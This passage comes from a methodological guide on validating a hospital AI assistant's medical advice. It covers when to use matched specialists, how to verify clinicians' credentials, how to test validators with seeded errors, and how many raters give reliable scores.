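The answers in internal medicine may have been worse. The researchers cite earlier work by Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues that found lower accuracy in the same three fields. Internists' strictness about their own field also can't explain the low scores in the other two. The researchers suggest those scores were low because the neurology cases were mostly rare and a written question can't show a rash. Only one physician rated each answer, so the data can't show whether a low score reflects a strict rater or a weak answer.

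Borgohain and Mariathas's underpowered analysis of the HealthBench grades doesn't settle the question either. Together, these studies weakly suggest that specialists are slightly stricter, but none shows that the extra strictness is correct.

### What specialists see and what they miss

The argument for specialists is strongest when errors look like good medicine. One physician in Xu and colleagues' study described a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure. The model recommended a large volume of fluid, which can be reasonable for injured kidneys but is dangerous for a failing heart. Because the answer was fluent and partly followed the textbook, a validator who had never managed such a patient could easily have approved it.

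The same example shows the limits of matching. If the hospital had filed the case under nephrology, the matching specialist would have been a kidney specialist, but the danger came from the heart. A good nephrologist would probably notice that danger because she sees many patients with heart failure. She is less likely to notice that a drug interacts with a patient's psychiatric medicine.

#### Standards that don't suit primary care

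Specialists see patients whom other doctors have already selected, which affects how cautious they think care should be. Suppose 1 in 1,000 headaches in a family practice has a dangerous cause, compared with 1 in 50 in a neurology clinic, and a certain symptom multiplies the odds of such a cause by ten. The symptom raises the risk to about 1% in the family practice and 17% in the clinic. A neurologist used to the higher figure may give the software a lower score for not recommending an immediate scan, although watching and waiting could be reasonable for the family doctor's patient.

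Feng and colleagues think the matching in their own design gives the best ratings of accuracy but may produce worse ratings of clinical utility. That is another reason to let the software's users score its usefulness.

Google's study of AMIE, an experimental AI system that talks with patients and plans their care, is a useful example of how to divide validation work. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios from five specialties. Trained actors played the patients in three text-chat visits per scenario and gave their own ratings. Specialist physicians rated the management plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them, and pharmacists validated a separate set of questions about medicines. The specialists rated AMIE's plans as no worse than the primary care physicians'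 overall, and as more precise and closer to guidelines.

Two features of this design protect against specialists applying unsuitable standards. The researchers based the scenarios on British guidance, which gave the specialists something to consult besides their own habits. They also had the specialists rate AMIE and the primary care physicians on the same scenarios, so a rater who was too strict would mark both down. A specialist who values thoroughness above all might still favour the system that writes longer plans. Palepu and colleagues note that two physicians with the same patient and information can reasonably choose different management.

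A rater's strictness matters more when a hospital is deciding whether to release a system than when it is comparing two systems. Suppose the hospital will accept unsafe advice in no more than 5% of outputs. If a generalist rejects 3 outputs in 100 and a specialist rejects 8, the system passes only if the generalist is the validator. In a comparison, a rater who is equally strict with both systems will often favor the same one whatever her specialty.

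### A rule for when to match

The benefit of matching depends on how many more errors the specialist would catch and how much harm those errors would do. For $n$ outputs with an error rate of $e$, let $s_m$ be the share of errors that a matched validator catches and $s_u$ the share that an unmatched one catches. Matching then catches this many more errors:

$$n \times e \times (s_m - s_u)$$

Suppose 5% of the assistant's recommendations are wrong, and a matching specialist catches 90% of the errors. For dialysis doses, a general physician might catch only half, so the specialist would catch two more of the five errors in every 100 recommendations. For simple urinary infections, the general physician might catch 85%, and the specialist would catch only one more error in every 400 recommendations. These catch rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.

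The gap between a generalist validator and a matching specialist widens when a condition is rare or its guidance is contested. Rarity here depends on how often the generalist treats the condition, not on how common it is in the population. Obstetricians see pre-eclampsia routinely, but a physician on a general ward may not see it for years. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians' scores agreed least on three cases of rare conditions.

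When guidance is clear and current, a careful generalist can check the answer against it. A generalist can't check the answer this way when guidelines conflict or leave the decision to clinical judgement. Physicians can disagree even about common conditions. When Xu and colleagues asked physicians to rank the analyses of each case, agreement on a common heart condition was among the weakest.

The hospital can turn this into a rule for each domain on its list. The minimum qualifications for judging accuracy and harm still apply.

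1. If the available generalists rarely treat the condition, use a matching specialist.
2. If they treat it regularly but an error could cause death or lasting injury and the guidance is contested, use at least two matching specialists, preferably from different hospitals. A single specialist might only be reporting her own preference.
3. If an error could cause death or lasting injury but the guidance is clear, let a generalist score every output with the guideline at hand. A specialist should then check a sample of the outputs that the generalist approved.
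4. If the likely harm is minor, let a generalist score the outputs and refer any that she is unsure about. Where the guidance is contested, she should accept any option that a recognized guideline supports.

In the third case, the specialist should mainly check the generalist's approvals, because unsafe advice that the generalist rejects has already failed validation. If she reviews 60 randomly chosen approvals and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate among approved outputs is just under 5%. That may be too high if an error could kill a patient, in which case she needs to review more approvals.

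A specialist should help classify every row, even if she never scores an output in it. Otherwise a generalist may call the guidance clear because she doesn't know it is disputed.

For the hospital with five domains, the rule might give these results:

| Domain and task | Do general physicians treat it regularly? | Is the guidance contested? | Who judges accuracy and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine: diagnosis | Yes | Seldom | General physicians, who are the matching specialists for this row |
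| Cardiology: routine drug choice | Yes | Seldom | General physicians, with a cardiologist checking a sample of approvals |
| Cardiology: blood thinners after a brain bleed | No | Yes | At least two specialists, including a cardiologist and a stroke specialist |
| Infectious disease: drug choice | Yes | Seldom, if the hospital has an antibiotic policy | General physicians with the policy, and an infectious disease specialist checking a sample of approvals |
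| Nephrology: dosing in kidney failure | No | Seldom | A nephrologist with a renal pharmacist |
| Obstetrics: triage | No | Seldom | An obstetrician, while emergency staff judge whether the advice is practical |

Cardiology now has two rows, because a general physician can judge recommendations about most heart drugs but not the decision about a patient who has recently had a brain bleed. Splitting the row also saves money, since the cardiologist doesn't have to read hundreds of routine recommendations. If the hospital can't find a specialist for a row that needs one, it can borrow one from a referral centre or keep the assistant from advising on the cases in that row.

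Little evidence supports the rule, so the hospital should test it on its own AI's outputs. It could have a generalist and a specialist independently rate the same 100 outputs as safe or unsafe, then review any disagreements. Suppose they disagree on ten, and the specialist is stricter on nine. If each were equally likely to be stricter, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the specialist probably applies a stricter standard.

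The specialist may still be wrong, so another clinician should review the ten cases against the guideline and, where possible, the patients' outcomes. If the generalist approved dangerous advice, the row needs a specialist from then on. If the specialist rejected reasonable advice because it differed from what her own clinic does, the hospital should correct the rubric and can leave the row to the generalist.

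## Check credentials and test competence

The rule above calls for a nephrologist to judge the hospital's advice on dialysis doses. Suppose a candidate says she has fifteen years' experience and attaches a photograph of her licence and a copy of her specialty certificate. The hospital has to confirm that these are genuine and then find out whether she can spot mistakes in the assistant's output, since neither document can show that.

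### How hospitals verify a doctor

US hospitals already check credentials whenever they take on a doctor. *Verification*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes primary-source verification, in which an organization confirms a qualification with whoever issued it or with an approved agent. It can do this by letter, documented phone call or secure website. The organization must make the check itself rather than rely on a copy of the licence, and must record the date, who checked, what they verified and the result.

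Hospitals can use approved shortcuts to check credentials. In its glossary, the Joint Commission accepts some agencies whose data are identical to the original source's, such as the American Medical Association with its Physician Masterfile. A hospital can also use a credentials verification organization, a company that does these checks for others.

The Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk*, which sets out the 2026 standards, requires hospitals to verify a doctor's licence, relevant training and current competence. Hospitals check the licence when they grant, renew or change the doctor's privileges (permission to provide particular kinds of care) and again when it expires. These standards cover people who treat patients, so a hospital that applied them to someone scoring stored answers would be doing more than they require.

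Even hospitals with trained staff make mistakes when checking licences. Vargas reports in *Joint Commission Update 2026* that inspectors in 2025 found licence checks that were weeks or months late. Some hospitals completed the checks only during or after the inspection. A validation team without credentialing experience should ask the hospital's medical staff office to do the checks.

### The six checks

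| Check | Where to look | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID, compared with the candidate on a video call | She is the person she claims to be | Whether she is a doctor |
| Active licence | State medical board, or the UK General Medical Council (GMC) register | She may practise medicine there now | Her specialty |
| Disciplinary record | State board, Federation of State Medical Boards, National Practitioner Data Bank, or GMC register | No action on record | Problems that nobody reported |
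| Specialty | The specialty board that certified her, or the UK specialist register | She met the standard for that specialty | Whether she still practises it |
| Current practice | The department where she works | How many patients of this kind she treats | How well she treats them |
| Conflicts of interest | Signed declaration and public payment records | What she or a company disclosed | What they left out |

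The team should match the licence number as well as the name, because two doctors can share a name. A UK doctor can also be on the medical register without a licence to practise, so the team has to read the whole entry.

A single state board may not know about disciplinary action taken elsewhere. Becker's ASC Review's *3 things to know about the top HR standard challenge* lists the Federation of State Medical Boards as an accepted source for all actions against a physician's licence. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal collection of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, is not open to the public. A software company generally can't search it but can ask the candidate to request her own report.

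Most specialty certificates in the US come from the 24 boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties, which Tam and colleagues also used to classify studies. The candidate needs a nephrology certificate, since one in internal medicine alone doesn't show that she trained in kidney disease. In the UK, the specialist register lists doctors whose training or experience the GMC has accepted as specialist level and gives each doctor's specialty.

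To check her current practice, the hospital should ask her department how many adults on dialysis she treated in the past year and whether she adjusts their drug doses. A list of her privileges is useful too, but it only shows what she is allowed to do.

Conflicts of interest are the hardest to verify. The federal Open Payments database lists payments to doctors from makers of drugs and medical devices. A company whose software falls outside the legal definition of a device may not have to report its payments, so finding none in the database is weak evidence that a doctor has no conflict.

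#### The provider registry's limits

Anyone can look up a health professional's listed specialty in the US registry of National Provider Identifiers (NPIs), the numbers used for billing, but applicants choose their own specialty codes. CMS's *Medicare Provider and Supplier Taxonomy Crosswalk Methodology* (2020) explains that the registry does not verify that someone who chooses a physician code is a physician or has that specialty.

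According to CMS's *NPI Fact Sheet*, having an NPI does not ensure that a provider is licensed. Some taxonomy code definitions mention a specialty board, but NUCC, the committee that maintains the codes, warns in *Does choosing a taxonomy code mean I met the licensure/certification requirements* that choosing such a code doesn't mean the provider met that board's requirements.

The registry still has some use as an identity check because it validates individual providers' social security numbers, according to CMS's *National Plan and Provider Enumeration System*. Brown University's *National Plan and Provider Enumeration System* lists death and fraud among the recorded reasons for deactivation, so a deactivated entry is also worth investigating.

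Feng and colleagues used this registry to match physicians to questions, so their matching depends partly on what physicians reported about themselves. Most presumably reported honestly, and that may be good enough for a survey. But a hospital about to rely on one nephrologist's judgement should check with the specialty board.

### What recruitment platforms claim

AI developers often hire doctors through online platforms. Denison (2026), in *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare*, describes the checks at one of them, Prolific. The article is the company's own marketing, and these are its claims:

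- It has more than 20,000 health professionals with checked credentials, in over 35 specialties.
- Fewer than one in seven applicants reach the verification stage.
- It checks credentials against professional registers, such as the GMC's in the UK and the NPI registry in the US.
- Clients can also have clinicians assessed on how well they judge a model's diagnostic reasoning or treatment advice.

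The third claim describes two different checks. A GMC entry shows whether a doctor is registered and licensed, while an NPI entry shows neither. Prolific says it also checks specialties, but the article doesn't explain how. A buyer should ask for the source and date of the check on each American doctor.

The assessment of judgement is more promising because few credential checks include one, but Denison gives no pass rate or error rate for it. He describes an eight-month project in which a panel of 20 clinicians worked for an AI lab. Of 492 places filled, 465 led to approved submissions and none to a rejected one. That suggests the clinicians did the work as asked, but it doesn't show how often they were right.

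#### When someone else uses the account

Even a correct credential check fails if someone other than the verified doctor does the work. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content, but sellers kept offering "verified" accounts on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. The main AI training companies ban resale and say they have safeguards against it.

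AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts. It notes that companies such as Outlier pay according to what is customary in each country, so a buyer can earn more for the same task with an account from a richer country. Both reports cover AI training work in general, so they don't show how often people pose as doctors. But specialists' accounts are probably at least as attractive to a buyer, since specialist work tends to pay more. The hospital should confirm the candidate's identity on video when she takes her test, and repeat the check without notice during the project.

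#### Terms for relying on a platform

Hospitals face a similar problem with telemedicine, where a doctor employed elsewhere treats their patients by video. Under the Joint Commission's standards, a hospital may rely on the other organization's credential checks if a written agreement sets certain terms. The other organization's standards must be at least consistent with the hospital's own, and it must supply a current list of each doctor's privileges. The doctor needs a licence that the patient's state issued or recognizes. The hospital reviews the doctor's work and sends the other organization information from the review, including complaints and any harm to patients.

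A contract with a recruitment platform could use similar terms. The platform would supply the source, date and result of each check and report any change in a validator's status. The hospital would tell the platform when a validator performed badly, so that the next client doesn't hire that person without knowing about it.

### The Aloe evaluation and privacy

In *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) present Aloe, their family of open medical language models. They invited evaluators through a mailing list of 13,000 physicians who belonged to a medical college in Spain. This was a better source than most, because membership is good evidence that somebody is a doctor.

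*The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), a preprint, describes a study in which 49 evaluators answered 695 comparisons. Each comparison showed a health question from Reddit and answers from two unnamed models, and the physician chose the better answer. The team asked for at least five years of clinical practice, but the preprint describes this as ideal and "not mandatory", so some evaluators may have had less. To comply with European privacy law, the team did not store names, ages, specialties or years of experience. Nobody can now find out whether the evaluators included a cardiologist, or how many had five years of practice.

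This trade-off was reasonable for the study's questions, which patients had written about general medicine. The researchers argue that most doctors could judge the answers whatever their specialty. It would be a bad trade-off for dialysis doses, because if an auditor asked who had approved a dangerous dose, the hospital could say only that a doctor had.

The missing details also make the result harder to interpret. None of the six pairs of models showed a statistically significant difference, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that the questions were easy for all the models. Some evaluators may also have missed differences that specialists would have noticed. The sample was also small. If the 695 comparisons were evenly divided, each pair had about 116, and one model would have needed to win roughly 59% of them for the difference to be significant.

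The paper cites multiple evaluators per question as a safeguard against differences in expertise. But the 669 questions received 695 answers, an average of barely one each. Everyone saw the questions in the same order, so probably several physicians judged the early questions and few or none judged the later ones.

#### Keep the evidence without publishing names

European privacy law lets organizations keep an evaluator's specialty on file, provided they have a lawful reason to hold personal data and keep only what the purpose requires. Checking domain fit requires knowing the evaluator's specialty, but not their date of birth.

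The hospital can keep two files. The first links each validator's name and licence number to a random code, and only the medical staff office can open it. The second contains the code, specialty, approved domains, a range for years of experience (such as 5 to 10), the date of each check and the test results. Researchers and auditors work from the second file. If an auditor doubts an entry and asks for the check to be repeated, the office can do so without revealing the validator's name.

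Coded records can still identify people. If a region has only one paediatric nephrologist, her specialty reveals who she is. Public reports should therefore give counts for each domain and merge very small groups. In Europe, the coded file also remains personal data while the key linking codes to names exists, so it needs access limits and a deletion date.

The second file has to include specialties. Without them, an auditor would have to guess, as Borgohain and Mariathas did with HealthBench's physicians.

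### Test whether the candidate finds errors

A specialty certificate shows that a doctor once met a standard for treating patients. Validating AI recommendations is a different task, in which the doctor reads many fluent answers, most of them correct, and has to notice the few that are wrong. Even an excellent nephrologist may skim a familiar-looking paragraph and miss a dose that is ten times too high.

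The federal rule in the Joint Commission's crosswalk forbids hospitals to grant privileges solely because a doctor holds a certificate or belongs to a specialty society. Hospitals also evaluate a doctor's performance after granting a new privilege, and Vargas stresses that board certification, experience and reputation do not exempt a doctor from this evaluation. A hospital can treat each domain on a validator's list like a new privilege and test the validator on it.

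#### How to build the test

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in a test case. To build a test for the dialysis row, two nephrologists and a renal pharmacist could collect 40 of the assistant's outputs and make sure they are all correct. They would then put one error into each of 20 outputs. Real failures from earlier versions are the best models for these errors, because invented ones tend to be too obvious. The errors should include a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction, a guideline that doesn't exist and an omission, such as failing to mention that dialysis removes the drug.

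The candidate works alone, under supervision, with the references she would normally use. She doesn't know how many outputs contain errors. She marks each one acceptable or unacceptable, or declines to judge it, and explains any fault she finds. Flagging an output for the wrong reason doesn't count as finding the error. The people who built the test should also read her objections to outputs they considered correct, since she may have found a mistake they missed.

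#### What 14 out of 20 means

Suppose she finds 14 of the 20 errors, or 70%. With a sample this small, her true detection rate could be quite different. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates a plausible range from the share found, $\hat p$, and the number of seeded errors, $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

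A validator who catches 14 of 20 errors in a test may have a true detection rate of about 48% to 85%. Longer tests narrow this range slowly.

| Seeded errors | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 60 | 42 | 57% to 80% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

The uncertainty affects how many real outputs she has to review. The earlier figure of 99 error-free cases for ruling out a 3% error rate assumed a validator who catches every error. If she catches 70% of errors, she needs 142 cases. Across the whole interval, the number ranges from 116 to 207.

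A test with 20 errors to catch is still a useful screen. If the pass mark is 15, someone who catches 90% of errors passes about 99% of the time, and someone who catches half passes only 2% of the time. But someone who catches 70% passes 42% of the time, which is close to chance. The hospital can give borderline candidates a second set of cases and combine the results, as long as it sets this rule before anyone takes the test.

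#### False alarms

A candidate could find every error by rejecting every output, which is why the test needs correct outputs too. Suppose candidate A finds 18 of the 20 errors but also rejects 10 of the 20 correct outputs. Candidate B finds 14 errors and rejects one correct output. If $e$ is the share of real outputs that are wrong, $s$ the share of errors a validator catches and $f$ the share of correct outputs she rejects, the share of her rejections that are justified is

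$$\frac{e \times s}{e \times s + (1-e) \times f}$$

With 5% of outputs wrong, 200 outputs contain 10 errors.

| Candidate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| B | 7 | About 10 | 42% |

Candidate A catches two more errors than B, but somebody has to sort through her 104 rejections to find them. If nobody does, those rejections will make good software look dangerous. The extra review may be worthwhile for obstetric triage, where a missed error could kill a woman. For routine advice, B is the better choice, and a second validator can look for the errors B missed.

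#### Declined cases and time

A validator needs the right to decline a case without losing pay, or she has a reason to guess. The test should count declined cases separately. If she declines 5 of the 20 faulty outputs and finds the error in 14 of the other 15, she detects 93% of the errors in the cases she judged but 70% of the errors overall. The hospital should report both figures.

The reasons for declining a case also matter. A nephrologist who doesn't treat pregnant women shows good judgement when she declines a pregnant patient's case. But if she declines a quarter of ordinary dialysis cases, she shouldn't be approved for that row, even if she judges the rest perfectly.

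Time per case helps explain a score. Someone who finishes 40 outputs in 20 minutes has averaged 30 seconds on each and can't have checked many references. Slow work isn't necessarily careful, so the hospital should not reward time alone. But the test should match the pace of the real job, because someone who scores well with ten minutes per case may not do as well with two.

#### Continue testing during the work

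Half the test outputs contain errors, compared with perhaps 5% in practice. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so a validator may do worse at work than in the test. The hospital can check this by seeding a few errors in her ordinary batches. She should know that it does this, but not where the errors are. Seeded outputs must stay in the offline review queue, where no one can use them to treat a patient.

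Vargas reports that many hospitals assess every specialty with generic figures such as length of stay and completed records, which reveal little about a psychiatrist or an anaesthetist. The number of cases a validator completes would be a similarly generic measure. Her detection rate in each domain is much more informative.

### The validator record

The hospital can keep the results in one record per validator. This is an invented example for the dialysis row.

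| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Validator | Code N-07; the medical staff office holds the name |
| Domains approved | Drug dosing for adults with kidney failure, dialysis unit, English |
| Domains not approved | Children, pregnant women, transplant patients |
| Credential evidence | Active state licence, no disciplinary action found, nephrology certificate; source, date, checker and result for each |
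| Current practice | Treated 60 adults on dialysis in the past 12 months, confirmed by her department |
| Interests | One paid lecture for a dialysis company; none with the software's maker |
| Test | 17 of 20 errors found (interval 64% to 95%), 1 of 20 correct outputs rejected, median four minutes per case; date and software version |
| Cases declined | 3 of 120, all involving pregnancy |
| Approval | Who approved her, when, and the date it expires |

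The list of domains she is not approved for is meant for the person who assigns cases, who might otherwise send her the case of a child on dialysis.

#### When to renew it

Yearly renewal is a sensible default, but licences can lapse or change at any time. NCQA accredits US health plans, and its *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2025 HPA Standards and Guidelines* (2025) includes an option to review sanctions, limitations and expired credentials at least every 30 calendar days. The hospital could use that interval for licences and discipline, since a register search takes minutes. Checks can also be out of date by the time a validator starts. According to ProviderTrust's vendor summary, *What Payers Really Need to Know About*, NCQA cut the time that accredited organizations have to act on verified credentials from 180 days to 120.

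Some events should trigger a review of the record straight away:

- Her licence expires, or a board restricts it.
- She stops treating the relevant patients or moves to a different kind of practice.
- She acquires a financial interest in the developer or a competitor.
- The hospital wants her to cover another domain.
- A new guideline changes the correct answers in her domain.
- The software changes enough to make different kinds of mistakes.
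- She misses several hidden errors, or starts declining many more cases.

The scope of a validator's review should depend on what prompted it. If her licence lapses, she should stop work until it is active again. A new software version calls for a short test on its typical failures, but no new check of her certificate. If she did poorly on the hidden errors, another validator should also recheck outputs she recently approved.

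#### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can begin with one approved output and trace it back to the person who approved it:

1. Who judged this output, and did her approval cover the patient group and task as well as the specialty?
2. Which source confirmed her licence and specialty, and did the check come before she started work?
3. What shows that she was treating such patients at the time?
4. How many seeded errors did she find in this domain, how many correct outputs did she reject, and on which software version?
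5. Which cases did she decline, and who judged them instead?
6. Did she have an interest in the result?
7. How does the hospital know that she did the work herself?
8. Has it ever refused or removed a validator because of a test result?

If the answer to the last question is no, the auditor should ask to see the test. Every candidate may have been good, but the test may also be too easy, or the hospital may ignore the scores.

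## Choose the panel size and settle disagreements

If a hospital's only validator is a nephrologist who catches 70% of the errors in the assistant's dialysis advice, the other 30% get past her. The hospital also can't tell whether a low average score reflects the software or her strictness. More validators help with both problems, but the number needed depends on the purpose. To compare two versions of the software, the hospital needs an average score that would change little if other clinicians had done the rating. To keep dangerous advice out, it needs at least one validator to notice each error.

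### How many raters a stable average needs

For one rater, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between outputs divided by the total variance:

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The total variance includes differences between outputs, differences in how strict the raters are, and a remainder. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) divides the remainder into a rater's reaction to a particular output and random inconsistency.

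This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and ignores differences in how strict the raters are overall. A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC indicates systematic bias between raters (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). A hospital with a fixed pass mark should use absolute agreement, because one strict rater can push a system below the mark.

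Averaging several raters' scores reduces everything except the real differences between outputs. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k \, r}{1 + (k-1) \, r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{R_k(1-r)}{r(1-R_k)}$$

*CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. Thirty senior clinicians rated six care plans for one complicated case of type 2 diabetes, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5. Four AI systems and two physicians had written the plans, and the clinicians didn't know who had written which. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.045 for the diagnosis to 0.771 for treatment with Western medicine (the plans also covered traditional Chinese medicine). A reliability of 0.8 would require 2 raters for the treatment scores and 85 for the diagnosis scores. Averaging all 30 clinicians' diagnosis scores gave a reliability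 of only 0.585.

The variances in the table suggest an explanation other than the clinicians being unable to agree on what a good diagnosis was. These variances follow from the averages, standard deviations and test statistics that Zhang and colleagues published.

| | Diagnosis | Western treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the six plans' average scores | 3.70 to 4.33 | 1.37 to 4.07 |
| Variance between plans | 0.04 | 1.90 |
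| Variance between clinicians rating the same plan | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Single-rater ICC | 0.045 | 0.771 |
| Raters needed for a reliability of 0.8 | 85 | 2 |

The clinicians disagreed somewhat more about diagnosis than about treatment, but the main difference is that the six plans had similar diagnoses, while the three general-purpose models did very badly on treatment. If the plans had differed as much in diagnosis as in treatment, the same disagreement between clinicians would have produced an ICC of 0.69, and two raters would have been enough.

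*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) found the same effect in a different setting. Its four raters agreed most closely about four models that stayed at the lowest stage of the scale, yet the agreement coefficient for those models was below zero. A hospital that gets a low ICC should check whether the outputs differed before blaming the raters.

#### One case is not enough

An ICC from six plans for one patient is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval for the diagnosis scores runs from 0.009 to 0.259, so the number of raters needed could be anywhere from 12 to 441. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, four raters scored recommendations for 151 patients, and the interval around their agreement was 0.668 to 0.741. This interval is probably narrower because the study had more patients, though it used a different coefficient, so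 the widths aren't strictly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues collected 180 ratings of each quality. With the same effort, three clinicians could have rated 60 plans for different patients, which would have revealed much more about the software. The Spearman-Brown formula can't help choose between more raters and more plans because it covers only the number of raters. *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, an older study of doctors rating online medical advice, suggests generalizability theory, which estimates the effect of adding both raters and items.

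The formula also assumes that new raters resemble the existing ones. In *Better Together*, a study of people rating intelligence reports, average reliability was 0.498 with two raters, 0.608 with three and 0.897 with fifteen. From the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen. The match is close partly because every group came from the same 15 people. A hospital that adds a pharmacist to a panel of nephrologists can't count on the formula being as accurate.

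### Rewrite a vague criterion before adding raters

If the outputs clearly differ and the ICC is still low, the criterion may be too vague. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, raters scored AI answers for patients recovering from surgery to join bones in the lower back. The ICC for patient safety was 0.246 for one rater and 0.494 for an average of three. Reaching 0.8 would take 13 raters, and few hospitals could find that many for one domain on their list.

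Replacing "Is this answer safe?" with questions that have a definite answer costs much less than adding raters. For example, raters could check whether the answer tells the patient to get urgent help for new leg weakness or loss of bladder control. Adding raters would only give a more stable average of different interpretations of "safe".

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested one kind of redesign in *CQA-Eval*. Six physicians judged 300 answers to real patients' questions, with three assigned to each answer. They judged some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. The table shows their agreement as Randolph's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that doesn't depend on how common each label is. The ranges come from two ways of combining the sentence ratings.

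| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

A physician can check whether a single sentence is correct, but has to read the whole answer to judge its relevance. Physicians agreed little about risks whether they rated single sentences or whole answers, probably because they had to think of what was missing. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks. A hospital could have a specialist list the warnings each answer needs before anyone sees the software's output.

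Rating six sentences of an answer took about 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences gave similar results to rating six in about half the time. Rating only three is reasonable for estimating average quality but dangerous for approving individual answers, because a fatal dose may be in a sentence that nobody read.

### What a second reader adds

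If two validators each find 70% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they find 91%. A realistic amount of training is unlikely to improve one validator that much.

But misses are rarely independent. Suppose 20 of 100 errors involve psychiatric drugs that neither of two nephrologists knows well, so both miss all 20. Each also misses 10 of the other 80. If those misses are independent, the nephrologists have only about one of them in common, so together they find about 79 of the 100 errors.

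A third nephrologist with the same blind spot would bring the total to 80. A pharmacist who finds only half of the errors of each kind would bring it to 89, although she is a weaker validator overall. This is the best reason to mix professions, hospitals and places of training on a panel. The hospital should also compare which seeded errors its candidates missed, as well as how many, because two candidates who missed the same number make a good pair only if they missed different ones.

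The second validator has to work without seeing the first validator's verdict. If she sees "acceptable, Dr Shah", she may read less carefully, and the calculation no longer applies. Two validators can be enough to find errors if they work independently and have different weaknesses, but they can't form a majority when they disagree.

### Why physicians disagree

#### The HealthBench grades

HealthBench contains the largest set of physicians' judgements about AI answers. Physicians marked whether an answer met a written criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated where the variation in these marks came from.

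| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| The physician's general leniency | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| The particular case, and chance | 81.8% |

Replacing strict or lenient physicians would therefore change little. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the criterion's 15.8% does not measure bad wording. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9%. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the language of the criteria and the length of the answers together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Rewriting criteria may therefore help only a little. HealthBench's criteria were already fairly specific, though, so the result is weaker evidence about a rubric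 that asks for a "safety" score from 1 to 5.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which the question was clear but medicine had no settled answer. So before a hospital adds raters, it should check that its test cases include facts such as kidney function, pregnancy and current drugs. If a case omits a fact on purpose, the rubric should specify whether the software has to ask for it. These steps won't remove most disagreement, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

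The large remaining share is hard to interpret because about 94% of cases had only two graders and nobody graded the same case twice, so a physician's considered view of an unusual answer looks the same as a careless click. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer) only 53% of the time. A hospital can measure each validator's consistency with little extra work by having her regrade ten outputs a few weeks later.

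Other analyses also found limited agreement between physicians. OpenAI's original 2025 analysis, as Borgohain and Mariathas describe it, reported 55% to 75% agreement and attributed disagreements to causes such as ambiguous criteria, specialty and risk tolerance. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked 3,000 of the grades and found a macro-F1 of 0.681, on a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

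#### When experts apply different standards

Raters' general strictness mattered much more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their scoring. The single-rater ICC for each factor was between 0.087 and 0.295.

The psychiatrists agreed least on how clearly an answer explained the AI's limits. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and said in an interview that an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases.

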